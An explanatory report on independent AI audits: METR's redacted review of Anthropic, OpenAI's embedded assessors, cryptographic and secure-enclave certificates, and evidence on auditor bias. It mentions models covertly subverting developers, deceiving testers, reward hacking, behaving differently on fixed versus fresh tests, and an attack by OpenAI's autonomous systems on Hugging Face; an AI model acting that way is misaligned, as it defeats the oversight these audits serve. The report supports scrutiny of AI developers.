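METR could freely state its overall conclusions about risk, but some of the evidence was redacted. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR says it described every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, though some were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed.

Pieced together from METR's text and from Mowshowitz's and Lorica's accounts, the division looks roughly like this:

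| Readers can see | Readers have to take on trust |
|---|---|
| METR's conclusions about risk | Most of the evidence METR found most informative for them |
| The estimate of growth in test scores, and how it moves under other analyses | The analysis of what might slow research down |
| That AI probably caused most of the acceleration | Much of the reasoning about how to weigh conflicting internal evidence |
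| Which important kinds of evidence METR could not discuss | What that evidence contained |

The worst loss from the redactions may be the reasoning about conflicting evidence. METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to combine it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on a question where well-informed people could easily disagree, whereas with a single clear measurement they would only have to trust METR to copy it correctly. Mowshowitz takes the redactions as a hint that METR has a stronger case than it could print, which is a natural reading, but the ambiguity METR describes should temper it.

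The number of redactions is a poor measure of a company's openness, because it also depends on how much the reviewers saw and on the subject they covered. Anthropic cut nothing from the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, which covered another part of the same August risk report. But those reviewers worked from the internal report alone and had much less access than the November team, so they had seen fewer secrets that might need redacting. METR's spring pilot covered the danger of AI agents escaping control at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR reported that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. A company can share how it keeps agents under control more readily than the sources of its research speed, which a rival would most like to copy.

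METR's right to announce the redactions is valuable, but less so as redactions become routine. Suppose that 20 of 100 companies like Tallis, the invented company from earlier, have a serious problem. Auditors find it at 16 of them, and 8 of those companies strike the finding from the report. If the auditors must keep quiet about the cuts, the public sees 92 clean reports, 12 of which (13 per cent) hide a problem. If the auditors may say that something important is missing, the public sees 84 clean reports, only 4 of which (5 per cent) hide a problem, and readers can tell from the notices that the other 8 companies have one.

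Now suppose that 20 of the healthy companies also cut something important, for ordinary commercial reasons. The public sees 28 notices, and only 8 of them conceal a problem. A notice then raises the chance of a problem only from 20 per cent to 29 per cent, which is weak grounds for action. Only 4 of the remaining 64 reports hide a problem, so they are still fairly reassuring. Anthropic's redactions did less harm than those in the example because METR could publish its unwelcome conclusion anyway. But a reader can't infer much from heavy redaction alone when a company has real trade secrets.

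### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced four narrower projects in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, instead of inviting one evaluator to study one large question. The assessors are Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each gets "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what its project needs, according to a passage of the announcement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). These can include source code, training data, monitoring systems, conversations with researchers and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training).

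Apollo Research will send six people for four months to look for what it calls subversion, in which a model covertly works against its developers' intentions (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). If all six work full time, that makes 24 person-months, nearly four times what METR spent at Anthropic. The team will test four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. A single example from the logs would refute the third claim, but finding none would support it only to the extent that the team had searched widely and well.

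METR will study OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards a model for good results) and look for misbehaviour that the company's own tests and monitors missed. METR sets its own priorities within that run, and it can query saved checkpoints and read records of what the model did during training. This access is deep but covers only one run, so METR could not use it to learn whether another run had gone worse. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed that METR will test OpenAI's monitoring again.

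Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. It will use its tools to monitor and debug training runs. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some findings. This looks a lot like contract work to Mowshowitz. It may make OpenAI's models safer, but it is closer to consulting than to an audit because it isn't mainly meant to tell anyone outside the company whether a claim is true.

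Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has the shortest project and has published the most complete terms. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work, starting in early December, to review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (a model's habit of earning its reward without doing the task properly). Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one normally limited to OpenAI employees. They can read the models' raw written-out reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts and OpenAI's safety case documents. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs.

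OpenAI keeps a good deal of control over the project. It approves the Transluce staff who work on it, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It also decides whether to grant requests for more access. OpenAI supplies the devices the staff use, which protects its secrets but makes it harder to guarantee that the company cannot watch the tests, a safeguard that Brundage and colleagues consider important. As a check on this control, Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This gives OpenAI a reason to refuse fewer requests.

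If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce goes first to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives, and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also take concerns straight to the committee, which will receive the complete, unredacted findings. This gives Transluce a real way to appeal, but the announced process does not include anyone outside OpenAI and its foundation.

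The terms on publication are similar at the two companies, apart from unreleased models:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | About 2.5 full-time staff, eleven weeks | Six staff, four months | Six weeks |
| What the company may redact | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
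| What the evaluator may say about redactions | That they happened, and whether findings depended on the missing material | How they affect the conclusions and readers' ability to assess them | Whether they meaningfully affected the conclusions |
| Unreleased models | Their test scores contributed to the published estimate | Access to selected ones | Access to at least one, but no published results |

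The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the harshest of Transluce's terms, because the public has no other independent source on those models. If Transluce finds that the internal model deceives its testers more often than the released one, it can tell the board committee but not the public. A similar rule at Anthropic might have left METR's estimate based only on released models, which Mowshowitz says give a much less worrying picture. Some restriction is defensible because results on an unreleased model could reveal what a company is about to launch, but that concern justifies a delay until launch better than a ban.

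The pilot also allows another kind of delay. In September OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors, one of which gives the company time to fix findings before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The November announcement also provides for "responsible disclosure periods". Such a delay makes sense for a broken safeguard, as it does for a flaw in ordinary software, but less so for a judgement about overall risk, because there is nothing to patch and people may need to know the judgement while the model is in use.

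### Talking to the staff

OpenAI's rules about conversations with employees have drawn more criticism than its rules on redaction. Apollo may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If another employee approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

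In a statement quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo says it cannot publish anything based on employee discussions unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer at Tallis tells an assessor that the team skipped a safety test to meet a deadline. The assessor can look for proof in the records, such as a test that was scheduled but never run, and can publish if the records settle the matter. Otherwise, the assessor has to ask Tallis to confirm the engineer's account. If Tallis refuses, the public learns that it refused but not what the refusal was about.

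The rule is sensible in that it lets a company correct a false story before it appears under an auditor's name. Employees misremember, repeat rumours and sometimes carry grudges, and financial auditors also look for documents to back up what people tell them. But when an auditor asks for an attestation, the company learns that somebody talked, and a short approved list makes it easier to guess who. OpenAI also writes that list, so an employee with an uncomfortable story may well not be on it.

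Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. She thinks this is a serious loss because employees "tell you what you're missing." She also objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Messages written at the time might show who objected and what happened to the objection, while finished documents contain only the reasons a team gave afterwards.

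OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and can use a process to get company statements about things they learn informally. These options soften the rules, but OpenAI still makes the decisions. The company has a case for some control, because internal messages also contain customers' data, personnel matters and plans unrelated to safety, which would be hard to separate out for a six-week visit.

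OpenAI has also dismissed three researchers accused of sharing confidential information with METR, which is now one of OpenAI's assessors. An embedded programme can hardly work if each employee decides alone which secrets to share, because no company would then let evaluators in. An agreed channel also protects the evaluator, who might otherwise hold material that it can neither use nor return. But staff mostly go around a channel when they think it won't convey what they have to say, and they have more reason to think so when the channel is narrow. Whether or not the accusation is justified, other employees have seen that they can lose their jobs for giving METR the wrong document. Some of them will probably say less in approved conversations too, since it isn't always clear in advance what they are allowed to share.

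### The promise and the pilot

Altman promised "employee-like access" on 12 September in reply to Anthropic's pledge, after details had emerged of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The pilot doesn't deliver that access. Three days before OpenAI presented the programme, Transluce, one of the participants, wrote that its access "is not comparable to" that of an employee.

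Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors get deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models, chosen for the safety claims that matter most. An OpenAI spokesperson told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time. Ahmad's statement is compatible with the critics' complaint, because an assessor can have deep access to one training run and still lack an employee's freedom to look around, ask a colleague and notice something nobody thought to include in the scope.

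Mowshowitz is glad the pilot exists, thinks OpenAI picked credible partners, and points out that nobody forced the company to do anything, but he thinks the pilot plainly falls short of Altman's promise. OpenAI presented the pilot as meeting its commitments under a White House accord that AI companies had signed. Mowshowitz finds this plausible, but he reads the company's silence about the September promise as a sign that it is backing away from it. He hopes the pilot leads to something broader. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable.

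There is a little evidence that the pilot will lead to deeper access. Transluce and OpenAI have agreed that they intend to follow it with a more complete assessment in early 2027, using broader and deeper access, though they haven't settled the details. Transluce also plans to publish a list of refused requests, which outsiders can compare with what OpenAI allows in the second round. If OpenAI grants a request in the spring that it refused in December, they will be able to see that access has grown.

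Anthropic deserves some of the same scepticism. It says it wants to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what the company understands. METR's work partly narrowed that gap, but the November redactions left most of the gap between evaluators and everyone else in place. By mid-October, before METR's reports came out, Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. More evaluators would help with questions of competence, since two teams that see the same confidential information can check each other's judgement, but adding them would not by itself give the public more evidence.

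### Access is not evidence

Brookings, the Washington research institute, has argued that access is not evidence. Access gives an evaluator a chance to learn something, but the public learns only that the evaluator had access until the evaluator publishes something others can assess.

Cotra (2026) makes the fullest version of this case in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She was writing in a personal capacity, six weeks before her employer, METR, published its redacted report. She thinks it is premature to talk of "auditing" and "verifying" AI companies, because an auditor needs a precise claim and an agreed method for testing it, and the science of how AI systems might escape human control has produced few of either. Most of the companies' claims are too vague to confirm or refute. She thinks the field first needs much more evidence, which outside investigators should gather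 as scientists do and publish as fully as they can.

She gives three reasons for publishing. Competitors could learn from one another's safety practices, even though social and legal barriers keep them from sharing details privately. Scientists outside the companies could join the debate over standards, and their incentives would be different because they would suffer from a catastrophe but gain much less from speed. Other people could also evaluate the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody can easily tell whether the investigation was tough or friendly, so a company could get away with choosing a friendly evaluator.

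Cotra accepts that readers must trust an evaluator not to lie outright, but she thinks they should not have to trust its judgement on hard scientific questions. Her example is METR's August investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. METR withheld its prompts and code but explained its methods in an appendix, and she thinks a careful reader of the report can interpret the events about as well as she can.

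By that standard, METR's November assessment falls well short. Readers can argue about the index of test scores, because METR published the estimate and showed how it changes under other assumptions, but they can't do the same for the bottlenecks or the other internal evidence, where METR relied most on its own judgement. OpenAI's pilot may have the same problem, since Apollo has accepted that redactions can cover the evidence behind its conclusions. Apollo does at least start from four claims that are specific enough to be proved wrong, which is better than the vagueness Cotra complains of.

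Cotra's first reason for publishing evidence is that competitors could learn from it, which was Anthropic's main reason for redacting material. The two positions conflict only in part, because Cotra mainly wants companies to share how they train models to behave and how they monitor them, while Anthropic's redactions covered how it speeds up research. Someone who worries about the pace of AI could support both. But a study of acceleration can't easily separate the evidence that research is accelerating from the details of how, so METR may have chosen the question on which Cotra's standard is hardest to meet.

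Another option is to show the evidence to someone who can act on it. Transluce's full findings will go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. For Anthropic, Mowshowitz backs the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the company, and he wants legislators to ask for METR's full report and whatever else Anthropic knows. A subpoena would let elected officials find out how good the hidden evidence is without Anthropic's permission, and rivals would not see the trade secrets if Congress kept them confidential.

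## Can an audit be checked without revealing the model or the data?

A subpoena or a board committee lets one more party see the secret evidence, but everyone else still has to trust that party. For some audit results, the company or the auditor can instead publish a certificate that anyone can check, while keeping the model, and sometimes the test, secret. This works only for results that a computer can calculate, such as a test score. There are two methods, one based on mathematics and the other on special chips.

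Suppose Tallis, the invented company, also sells a model that reads job applications and recommends whom to interview. An auditor has 1,000 test applications, each with an answer that a panel of recruiters agreed on. The model passes if it matches at least 900 of those answers, and Tallis says its model matched 930. Tallis won't hand over the model because a rival could copy it, and the auditor would rather not hand over the test because Tallis could train on it.

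### Proving the score with mathematics

Tallis starts by committing to its model. It puts the model's weights and a random number through a function that returns a short string, then publishes the string. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes the two properties that matter: the commitment is hiding, so nobody can work out the weights from it, and binding, so Tallis can't later produce a different model that fits the same string.

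The auditor then sends the 1,000 applications. Tallis runs the model on them and produces a zero-knowledge proof, a file that lets a checker confirm that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that Tallis has weights that match the published fingerprint and give at least 900 right answers on these applications. South, Camuto and colleagues built a working version of this scheme in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) and named CV screening as one use for it.

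A proof system lets someone check a calculation without seeing the numbers in it. It turns each step into an equation that holds only if the step is correct. To show that 17 ÷ 5 is 3 when rounded down, for example, the prover supplies a remainder of 2, and the checker confirms that 17 = 3 × 5 + 2 and that 2 is less than 5. A model's answer takes millions of such steps. The proof system combines them into polynomials that would disagree almost everywhere if even one step were false, so the checker only has to test a few random points. The system masks the values at those points to hide the underlying numbers.

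A rejected applicant or a court could check the proof years later without trusting Tallis or the auditor about the arithmetic. They would still have to trust the cryptography and the people who wrote the proof software. Some proof systems also need public parameters that somebody has to generate honestly. One widely used set of parameters has had more than 75 contributors, and it is safe if at least one of them was honest.

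This protects Tallis's secrets better than the auditor's, though. Tallis has to run the model, so it sees every application, and *NanoZK* (2026) explicitly states that the same is true of its own system. The auditor therefore can't safely reuse the test. The proof also tends to reveal the model's general architecture, but not its weights.

### What the proofs cost

Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, went beyond test scores and proved how a model was trained. The developer commits to the training data and the finished weights, and proves that training on that data produced those weights. Outsiders can then request a calculation on the hidden material, such as a check for anything in the training set close to a particular photographer's work, and the developer returns the answer with a proof.

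The researchers tested this on small image classifiers and a simple film recommender. Proof systems work in whole numbers, so they had to round the figures used in training. The image models' accuracy was still within 0.7 percentage points of that of normally trained models. Checking whether the recommender was suppressing a film cost $0.42 for a rough answer from 600 samples and $10.59 for a precise one from 14,979. At that rate, checking Tallis's 1,000 applications would cost about $0.70 if its model were as small as the recommender. A copyright check on a set of flower photographs cost $108.

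The most expensive audit, which trained the recommender twice to see what a change would have done, cost $8,456. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues compare this with the $13 million that a large American company pays on average for a financial audit. The comparison favors their method because a financial audit covers a whole company, while theirs covered a recommender with 6,040 users.

Proving a language model's answers took much longer. South and colleagues needed 2.9 seconds to prove one answer from a random forest, a simple statistical model that could plausibly score job applications, so 1,000 answers would take 48 minutes. They needed 2,781 seconds for one answer from nanoGPT, a toy language model with 250,000 parameters that is far too small to read an application, so 1,000 answers would take 32 days. By February 2026, *Jolt Atlas* (2026) had cut the time for a nanoGPT of that size to about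 14 seconds per answer on a laptop, or about four hours for 1,000 answers.

Proofs for large models have improved so quickly that warnings about how much computation they need go out of date within months. In April, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) called zero-knowledge proofs computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters. In November, *Sable* (2026) reported proofs for a 32-billion-parameter model at 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per parameter per token. If each application and its answer total 500 tokens, Tallis's test would take between two and three and a half hours on one graphics chip. The same test would take more than five days at the speed of zkLLM, a 2024 system.

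Part of that gain comes from newer hardware, and Sable doesn't yet hide the weights, which is what Tallis most needs. FlashProve, another system in the same comparison, does hide them, and it proves a much larger model at a similar rate per active parameter. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) saves work by proving only a sample of a model's layers. It did this for a 70-billion-parameter model, but only in a single run. For a one-off test of 1,000 cases, cost is no longer a strong objection.

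### Letting a sealed chip run the test

The hardware method lets both sides keep their secrets. It uses a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts, so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip and publishes a certificate that lets anyone recognise the chip's signature. Tallis's test would run like this:

1. Tallis and the auditor agree on the software for the enclave, and both inspect it.
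2. The enclave starts, and the chip signs a fingerprint of the software it has loaded. Each side checks that this is the software it inspected.
3. Tallis sends its model in encrypted form, and the auditor sends the applications and the answer key the same way. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
4. The enclave runs the test, counts the right answers and releases only the total.
5. The chip signs a statement that links the model's fingerprint, the test's fingerprint and the score of 930. The enclave then shuts down.

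Tallis never sees the applications, so the auditor can use them again next year. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar design, in which the signed statement would go in a public log.

The two certificates look similar to a reader but rest on different things:

| | Zero-knowledge proof | Secure hardware |
|---|---|---|
| What it establishes | The committed model scored at least 900 on this test | A genuine chip, running the agreed software, recorded this score |
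| Does the auditor see the weights? | No | No |
| Does Tallis see the test? | Yes | No |
| What readers must trust | The cryptography and the proof software | The chip maker, the host and the software in the enclave |

The weak point of audits run in secure enclaves is that they require trust in the hardware. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, describes an attack called TEE.fail, which extracts signing keys from current chips with equipment that costs less than $1,000. Anyone with such a key could forge a certificate for a test that never took place. The attacker needs physical access to the machine, so Imamura recommends a neutral host. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) sensibly suggests full zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits where the parties want to rely on cryptography alone, and enclaves where they are willing to trust the hardware.

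The hardware method has also moved from toy examples to a commercial model in about two years. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, 2024) described a trial by the nonprofit OpenMined with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. The trial used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of data. Agreeing on and running the evaluation took 28 minutes, including 71 seconds of computing.

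Schnabl and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on ordinary processors. They had to compress it to fit, and it scored 51.4 per cent on a standard knowledge test, against 58.9 per cent for the uncompressed model on a graphics chip. They put the cost at 21.7 times that of a graphics chip, but their own prices, $5.80 per 100,000 tokens for the enclave and $0.12 for the graphics chip, suggest a factor of about 48. The 21.7 figure matches the cost of the same kind of processor without an enclave. Even at the enclave's price, Tallis's whole test would cost only $29.

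Graphics chips with built-in enclaves remove most of that penalty. In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a pilot on one such chip (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). The Singapore AI Safety Institute and AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller commercial models. AVERI used unreleased prompts from the benchmark maker MLCommons. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators couldn't see the weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the responses.

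This is progress, since both sides put actual secrets into the machine. But *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the technical account, was written by participants, many of them Google staff, and it openly describes several gaps. Google could not rebuild the model from open-source parts in time, so AVERI had to accept some code that nobody outside Google could inspect. Google's own services signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running. Google also owned the model and supplied the cloud, so the host was not the neutral party Imamura recommends. The figure of less than 5 per cent extra computing comes from a 2023 article by the chip maker NVIDIA, not from the pilot.

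AVERI's own staff graded the model's outputs. The enclave could protect the prompts and the weights, but it could not certify those grades. The paper doesn't report any grades, so the public learned that the method worked but not how safe the model was.

The pilot used a single graphics chip, but the largest models need many chips working together. Trask and colleagues say their next step is to use multiple chips. They also say the main bottleneck is now people, because lawyers have to write the agreements and engineers have to review the code. A standard procedure would help with both. NIST, the American standards agency, is working with OpenMined on evaluations of this kind to inform voluntary standards.

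### Is the audited model the one in use?

A certificate for 930 right answers doesn't help an applicant if Tallis then gives employers a cheaper model. Outsiders can't reliably detect the switch from the answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found no software method that holds up against a determined provider, particularly one that swaps models for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) offers a statistical test for partial swaps, but the tester needs the advertised model's weights, which Tallis keeps secret. Honest providers also run the same model in slightly different ways, so an unusual answer isn't proof of cheating.

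The fingerprint helps more with this problem. With zero-knowledge proofs, Tallis can attach to each recommendation a proof that the committed model produced it. Proving every recommendation would take a lot of computation, so South and colleagues suggest giving the answer at once and proving it later, or only when somebody challenges it. Random challenges can catch fairly rare cheating. If Tallis uses another model for 1 per cent of applicants, an auditor who challenges 300 recommendations at random has about a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one that came from the other model. Tallis must not be able to predict which recommendations the auditor will challenge, and it must keep the records it needs to prove them.

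With secure hardware, Tallis runs its everyday service inside an enclave too. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, this enclave compares the model's fingerprint with the audited model's and does not start if they differ. Otherwise, it signs each answer along with the audit score. This protects against both fraud and honest mistakes, such as deploying the wrong version.

Both solutions depend on what the fingerprint covers. Without touching the weights, Tallis could change the written instructions that the model receives with each application, or the filter that screens its answers. Applicants would then face a different system with the same fingerprint, so the commitment should also cover the instructions and the filter. Even a small change to the weights produces a new fingerprint and strictly requires a new audit, so a company that updates its model every week would need to automate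 the test.

Compression raises a similar difficulty. Schnabl and colleagues' method lets a company audit a compressed copy of its model and certify that the copy came from the original. The certificate does not show that the two behave alike, and the scores the researchers report, 51.4 and 58.9 per cent, suggest that the difference can matter.

### What a certificate leaves out

A proof that the model passed a test doesn't show that the test was any good. South and colleagues write that a certificate is "only as useful as the evaluation itself." If the recruiters on the panel were prejudiced, a score of 930 shows that the model has learned to agree with prejudiced recruiters. A single total can also hide a serious fault. Suppose 900 of the test applicants belong to a majority group and 100 to a minority. The model could judge 864 of the majority applicants correctly (96 per cent) but only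 66 of the minority applicants, and still score 930.

If Tallis publishes a proof for each answer, outsiders can later look for a gap between groups. Proving only the total reveals less, but prevents outsiders from checking for such a gap.

Imamura points out that a company can run many audits and show only the favourable ones. Suppose a model is right 88 per cent of the time, which is below Tallis's threshold. It has about a 3 per cent chance of getting at least 900 right on one fresh test of 1,000 cases, but about a 40 per cent chance of doing so at least once in twenty such tests. Each certificate would be genuine. Imamura proposes that customers or regulators specify in advance which test they require. It would also help if the auditor publicly registered each test before running it, so that a missing result was visible.

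A company may also behave differently under audit. Luck and colleagues found that a model can pass a fixed test yet do much worse on fresh cases, and they recommend test data that is independent of the model. Tallis should therefore publish the model's fingerprint before the auditor chooses the applications.

The company-wide audits that Brundage and colleagues recommend depend on much besides calculation. No program can prove that an engineer felt free to object to a release or that managers took the objection seriously. Like black-box queries, a certificate can't rule out that the company uses a more dangerous model internally, because a fingerprint identifies only what the company chose to submit. Anthropic could in principle prove that METR's redacted figures produce the result METR published, but not that METR weighed the conflicting evidence well.

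## Does being paid by the audited company bias an auditor?

When an audit depends on judgement, readers need the auditor to be willing to report bad news. In a client-paid audit, the company that would suffer from the bad news chooses and pays the auditor. Studies of pollution audits, bond ratings and factory inspections suggest that this makes auditors more lenient, but estimates of how much vary widely. The best experiment also changed several things besides payment.

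### When does it pay to report a problem?

Suppose an auditor discovers that the safeguards at Tallis, the invented AI company, fail in languages other than English. An auditor who cares only about money will report this if:

chance of exposure × loss if exposed > chance of losing the client × future fees

The left side is the expected penalty for hiding the problem, and the right side is the expected cost of reporting it. "Fees" here means what the auditor keeps after paying for the work.

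Suppose the auditor expects to earn $2 million from Tallis over the next few years, and thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Tallis will replace it after a bad report. Reporting costs the auditor $1 million on average. If it keeps quiet, there is a 5 per cent chance that somebody exposes the failure, in which case lawsuits and lost business would cost it $10 million. Keeping quiet costs only $500,000 on average, so the auditor keeps quiet.

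Each of the usual reforms changes one term:

| Reform | Term it changes | Now | Auditor reports if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second auditor rechecks a random sample of the work | Chance of exposure | 5% | Above 10% |
| Courts or regulators punish false reports more heavily | Loss if exposed | $10 million | Above $20 million |
| Somebody other than Tallis appoints the auditor | Chance of losing the client | 50% | Below 25% |
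| The auditor must leave after a fixed term | Future fees | $2 million | Below $1 million |

A bonus for accuracy would add a new term to the left side. Small reforms can also work together when neither would work alone. If only the chance of exposure changes, rising to 7.5 per cent, hiding the problem costs $750,000, which is still less than the cost of reporting it. If only the chance of dismissal changes, falling to 35 per cent, reporting costs $700,000, which is still more than the $500,000 cost of hiding. With both changes, hiding costs more than reporting, so the auditor reports.

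Having someone else pay the auditor does not by itself change any of the four terms. If a public fund paid but Tallis still chose the auditor, the auditor would have the same reason to keep Tallis happy.

Critics of credit-rating agencies similarly argue, according to *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025), that payment by the rated company distorts ratings to the extent that agencies don't fear penalties or a loss of reputation.

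### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in India, where a court introduced yearly audits of highly polluting plants in 1996. The plants hire and pay the auditors, who visit three times a year to measure pollution in the waste water and chimney gases. The state regulator can strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports, and an audit firm may not audit the same plant more than three years in a row. But plants and auditors told researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about $800. Many auditors were therefore probably not taking all the readings they reported.

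Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They randomly chose 233 of 473 plants to follow new rules for two years, while the other 240 carried on as before. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
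2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900). Plants under the old rules reported paying 24,000 on average.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

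Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old rules. For suspended particles, an air pollutant, auditors reported that 93 per cent of these plants met the legal limit and that 73 per cent fell in a narrow band just below it. But the colleges found 59 per cent over the limit.

At plants under the old rules, the colleges found about 56 per cent of readings within the limits across all pollutants, but auditors reported about 85 per cent. The new rules cut that 29-percentage-point gap by 23 points, so false "compliant" reports fell by 81 per cent. Roughly three plants in ten filed no audit in a given year, which could distort the comparison, but adjusting for the missing plants still leaves a fall of 19 points.

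Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from recruiting more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. For one common measure of water pollution, a fall of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, from an average of 191 at plants whose waste water got no further treatment. The legal limit was 30, so a plant could cut its pollution a lot and still break the law. The share of readings within the limits barely changed.

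This second result is less secure than the first. Its standard error implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.41, and the estimate drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the researchers cap the most extreme readings. They argue that those readings were genuine, because the plants had a record of heavy pollution. The dirtiest plants made almost all of the reductions, probably because they expected the regulator to act on more honest audits. The regulator rarely closed or disconnected a plant that was slightly over the limit, but it took or threatened such action in more than 70 per cent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit.

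The experiment can't isolate the effect of client payment, so it doesn't prove that such payment corrupts auditors. The new rules simultaneously changed who chose the auditor, who paid and how much, how likely a false report was to be discovered, and what the auditor earned for accuracy. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each change separately. They also doubted that some of the changes would work alone, since plants that could still choose their auditors would keep looking for lenient ones.

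The experiment does provide weaker evidence about two parts of the reform. The pollution levels auditors reported jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. Auditors at plants under the old rules also reported more accurately if a college had recently checked one of their plants. The experiment shows that auditors can be very unreliable when plants choose and pay them and almost nobody checks their work. It also shows that the same audit firms can do much better, but not how much of the improvement came from changing who paid them.

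### Bond ratings before and after 1974

A change at Standard & Poor's (S&P), the credit-rating agency, comes closer to isolating the effect of who pays. In 1970 its rival Moody's began charging the companies that issued bonds, but S&P kept charging investors until July 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds between 1971 and 1978. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's until S&P also began charging issuers, then rose until the difference disappeared. Since Moody's was rating the same bonds, a general improvement in the bonds can't explain the rise.

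S&P's ratings went up by about a fifth of a rating category on average, which Jiang and colleagues estimate saved an issuer about 0.1 percentage points in interest, or $51,000 a year in 1974. Ratings rose only for bonds likely to bring in higher fees and for bonds with weaker credit, whose issuers had more to gain from a generous rating. The simple model predicts this pattern, because an agency has more to lose by disappointing a client that pays high fees or badly wants a good rating.

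But the higher ratings may have been more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) looks at the same period and finds that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely at predicting defaults, relative to agencies paid by investors. When the issuer-paid agencies were more optimistic about a company, its later profits tended to be higher. The proposed explanation is that a company tells more to an agency it has a contract with.

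Both results can be right. An agency that learns more from its clients might rate most bonds more accurately while giving inflated ratings to a few profitable customers. Investors could easily gain more from the extra information than they lose from the inflated ratings. That is a serious argument for client payment, but it is much weaker if the few inflated ratings hide the worst risks.

### Who pays for a factory inspection?

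Clothing, toy and electronics brands hire auditors to check whether their suppliers' factories follow rules on child labour, wages, safety and working hours. Sometimes the brand pays, and sometimes it makes the factory pay. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one large auditing firm between 2004 and 2009. Auditors listed 8 per cent fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid, about 5.9 per audit instead of 6.5.

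The analysis compares each factory with itself over time, so fixed differences between factories can't explain the result. But nobody randomised who paid. Short and colleagues were mainly studying other influences on auditors and included payment as a control variable. Their interviews suggested that brands did not decide who paid based on how many violations a factory had, which is reassuring but not conclusive.

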